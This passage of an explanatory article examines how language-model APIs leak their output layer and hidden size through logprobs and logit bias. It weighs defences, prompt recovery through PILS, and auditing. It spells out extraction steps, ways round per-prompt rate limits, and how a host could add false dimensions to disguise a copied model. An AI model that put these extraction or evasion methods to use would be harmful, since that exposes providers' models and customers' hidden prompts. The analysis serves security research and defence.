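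A block-list leaks even more if the API also returns logprobs that take the bans into account. Suppose the toy model's API returns the top two logprobs for the prompt whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 0. The first call returns tokens 3 and 2. Banning token 3 gives tokens 2 and 1, and banning both 3 and 2 gives tokens 1 and 4. The two logprobs differ by 1 in each call. Because each list shares a token with the one before, the differences can be added to get log-ratios of 1, 2 and 3 for tokens 1, 2 and 3 against token 4, which give the complete output.

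The safety of a block-list therefore depends on its length. With at most 300 bans and the top five logprobs, an attacker can see the logprobs of 305 tokens for any prompt, far fewer than a large model's hidden dimension d. A list that allowed several thousand bans would expose the subspace.

### Restricting how people use logit bias

Providers could keep logit bias but refuse to return logprobs in the same request. An attacker would then have to use the search that doesn't need logprobs, which Carlini and colleagues estimate is ten times as expensive.

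Finlayson and colleagues reply that this protection lasts only until someone publishes the output subspace. After that, anyone can recover a full output by searching for about d logits instead of V.

The provider can't close the leak by rewriting W in a different form, because the subspace changes only if the model's possible outputs change. A little retraining would change it and defeat exact uses such as the signature test. But someone who wants approximate probabilities could probably keep using the old subspace for a while, especially if they measured more than d tokens.

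This also limits how much new API rules can protect a model that is already available. Anyone who had collected the subspace of gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 by February 2024 could have kept using it for as long as OpenAI served that version with the same W and still accepted logit bias.

Rate limits address the problem more directly. Carlini and colleagues propose allowing only d̃/5 biased calls per prompt, where d̃ is a size the provider chooses. Each call returns five values, so an attacker can measure at most d̃ logits for a prompt, which hides the size of any model whose d is at least d̃. For such a model, the limit also stops people who already know the subspace, because they need more than d logits from each new prompt. Few legitimate users would send hundreds of biased calls for the same prompt.

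The proposal has several drawbacks. If the provider set d̃ to the model's real size, the limit would reveal d. The provider would also have to remember every user's queries. Because one person can open many accounts, it would have to count calls across all users, which creates privacy risks.

The limit also has to apply to each position in a text instead of each prompt. If an API accepts raw text, an attacker can get the logits that follow "A x" by sending "A x" as a prompt, or by sending "A" and forcing the model to write "x". For d̃ = 4,096, the limit is 819 calls per prompt, which gives 3,276 logits with the reference-token method. Using both routes gives 6,552 logits for the same position, more than enough to reveal a d of 4,096.

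Providers could also look for suspicious query patterns, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated such detectors in other areas of machine learning.

### Altering the outputs or the model

Adding noise to the logits hides the exact values. The noise should be the same whenever a user repeats a prompt, because otherwise the attacker can average it away. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to logits from GPT-2, ada and babbage and extracting the layers again. They write that more noise makes extraction harder but the outputs less useful.

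The trade-off is much worse for hiding d than for hiding W. With 6,000 prompts and 100,000 tokens, an attacker can detect a dimension until the noise is about 60 times that dimension's typical effect on a log-ratio. If 4,096 dimensions contribute equally, their combined effect is √4,096 = 64 times that of any single one. Noise large enough to hide d would then be about as large as the normal variation in the logits, which would make the logprobs nearly useless. With 20,000 prompts, an attacker could tolerate noise almost 100 times a dimension's typical effect.

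Storing a model's weights with fewer bits adds some noise as a side effect, but not enough to stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues attacked Llama 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same hidden size from the same number of queries each time. Even if rounding changes W, the matrix still has only d columns.

A provider could instead mislead the attacker about d by adding columns to W and feeding them random numbers:

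$$\ell = Wh + Ez$$

Here E holds the extra columns, which are perpendicular to those of W, and z is a vector of random noise. The provider makes E large enough to look like a real part of the model and small enough to barely affect its predictions. With 256 extra columns, Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has d = 768, look like a model with d = 1,024. The extra columns make the final multiplication a third larger.

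The false dimensions hide only the size of the real output subspace. If z stays the same whenever a user repeats a prompt, the outputs lie in a 1,024-dimensional subspace that contains the real one. An attacker can still use this larger subspace to recover full outputs, but must measure 1,024 tokens instead of 768. If z changes with every call, the attacker can average many calls to reduce the effect of the false dimensions, though this is expensive. A dishonest host could also add false dimensions to a copied model to make it look unrelated to the original in a test that counts dimensions.

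The most thorough defence is a model without the bottleneck. Adding a wider nonlinear layer before the logits would take more than V² parameters. Finlayson and colleagues suggest instead using models that read and write bytes, which have 256 possible outputs, a number smaller than the hidden size. Such a model would also avoid problems caused by splitting text into tokens, such as poor knowledge of spelling, but the provider would have to train it from scratch.

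Byte-level outputs would hide W's geometry but make full distributions easier to recover. At four values per call, an attacker could recover a distribution over 256 bytes in 64 calls, compared with 25,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Auditors would lose the subspace, ellipse and ranking signatures, because all three require a vocabulary larger than d.

### A vulnerability or a means of accountability

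Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a vulnerability, although they see no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer. They are concerned because this was the first precise information anyone had stolen from a deployed transformer, and later attacks might take more. They leave open whether the leak threatens developers more than distillation, which needs only ordinary access. Research since then on earlier layers assumes direct access to the model's internals, so the deeper extraction they worried about hasn't happened through ordinary APIs so far.

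In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues took the opposite view and called the leak a feature. They argued that customers will trust a provider more if they can detect unannounced changes, and that auditors can check a model without seeing its weights. Knowing d doesn't let a competitor recover W exactly or build a better model. Full outputs do help people steal models and recover prompts, but these threats were already known, and the new methods only make the attacks more efficient. The researchers concluded that providers didn't need to change their practices.

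The argument about efficiency is the weakest part of their case, because it depends on attacks staying expensive, but their cost can fall quickly. PILS needs far fewer logprobs per step than L2T did and recovers far more prompts. Finlayson helped create PILS, and the PILS paper is more cautious than his work from the year before. It warns developers not to rely on the cost of queries, or on training a model to keep secrets, to protect sensitive prompts.

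Still, PILS threatens only some hidden prompts, because an attacker must be able to request logprobs while the prompt is in place. People who use a company's chatbot usually can't do this, since the company's server calls the API and passes on only the text. The prompts at risk are mainly those that a provider or reseller adds to requests that customers send to the API themselves. Customers may have a legitimate interest in those prompts, because they affect the answers the customers pay for.

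To let customers identify a model without exposing its parameters, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues propose that an API return the order of the top d tokens but not their probabilities. This could also help the provider. If someone posts weights that they claim to have stolen from a closed model, anyone could collect a few rankings from the API and test whether those weights can produce them. If they can't, the weights aren't the real ones.

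The test uses only W, so someone who had stolen the output layer alone could attach it to another network and pass. The researchers' conclusion that anyone who passes must have the true weights is therefore too strong.

The proposal also requires far more ranked tokens than providers return. For d = 4,096, an API would have to return 4,096 of them, while OpenAI returns at most 20, which is far too few to identify a large model.

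### Who gains and who loses

The table compares four levels of access. It assumes that users can't get around a limit by banning tokens or adding biases.

| What the API returns | What outsiders can check | What they can learn about W |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether sampled text has changed | Nothing, by known methods |
| Top 20 logprobs | Small changes over time | Nothing, by known methods |
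| Order of the top d tokens | Whether a known W could have produced an output | d and a poor approximation of W |
| Logprobs of any token | Whether two outputs share a subspace, and what kind of update occurred | d, and W up to an unknown matrix |

Each step up the table gives providers of closed models some more secrecy. Returning logprobs for only the top 20 tokens, instead of for any token, protects d and W completely, as far as anyone knows. Returning only text doesn't protect them any further, but it may make distillation harder, though a competitor can still train on the text.

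Outside auditors lose the most from that last move. Chauvin and colleagues' methods for detecting changes need either a few logprobs or a temperature of zero, and GPT-6 Astra offers neither. Auditors can still compare sampled text, but text-only audits raise false alarms when a provider changes a setting such as the amount of reasoning. Researchers who train probes on recovered hidden states also lose access, because they need logprobs for hundreds or thousands of tokens.

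The W of an open-weight model is already public, so a host that withholds logprobs protects no secret about the output layer. Withholding them saves some bandwidth and makes it harder for customers to notice that the host has quantised the model or replaced it with a cheaper one. Most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found were in open-weight models.

For closed models, the best compromise is probably to return the top 20 logprobs, calculated before any bias or ban is applied. Customers could still use logit bias to control text, but an attacker would get too few equations to learn anything about W. Providers would also need to limit biased calls to guard against the search that works without logprobs. Customers could use the logprobs to detect changes to the model. In tests by Chauvin and colleagues, tracking a few logprobs was more sensitive than comparing sampled text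 and about 1,000 times cheaper.
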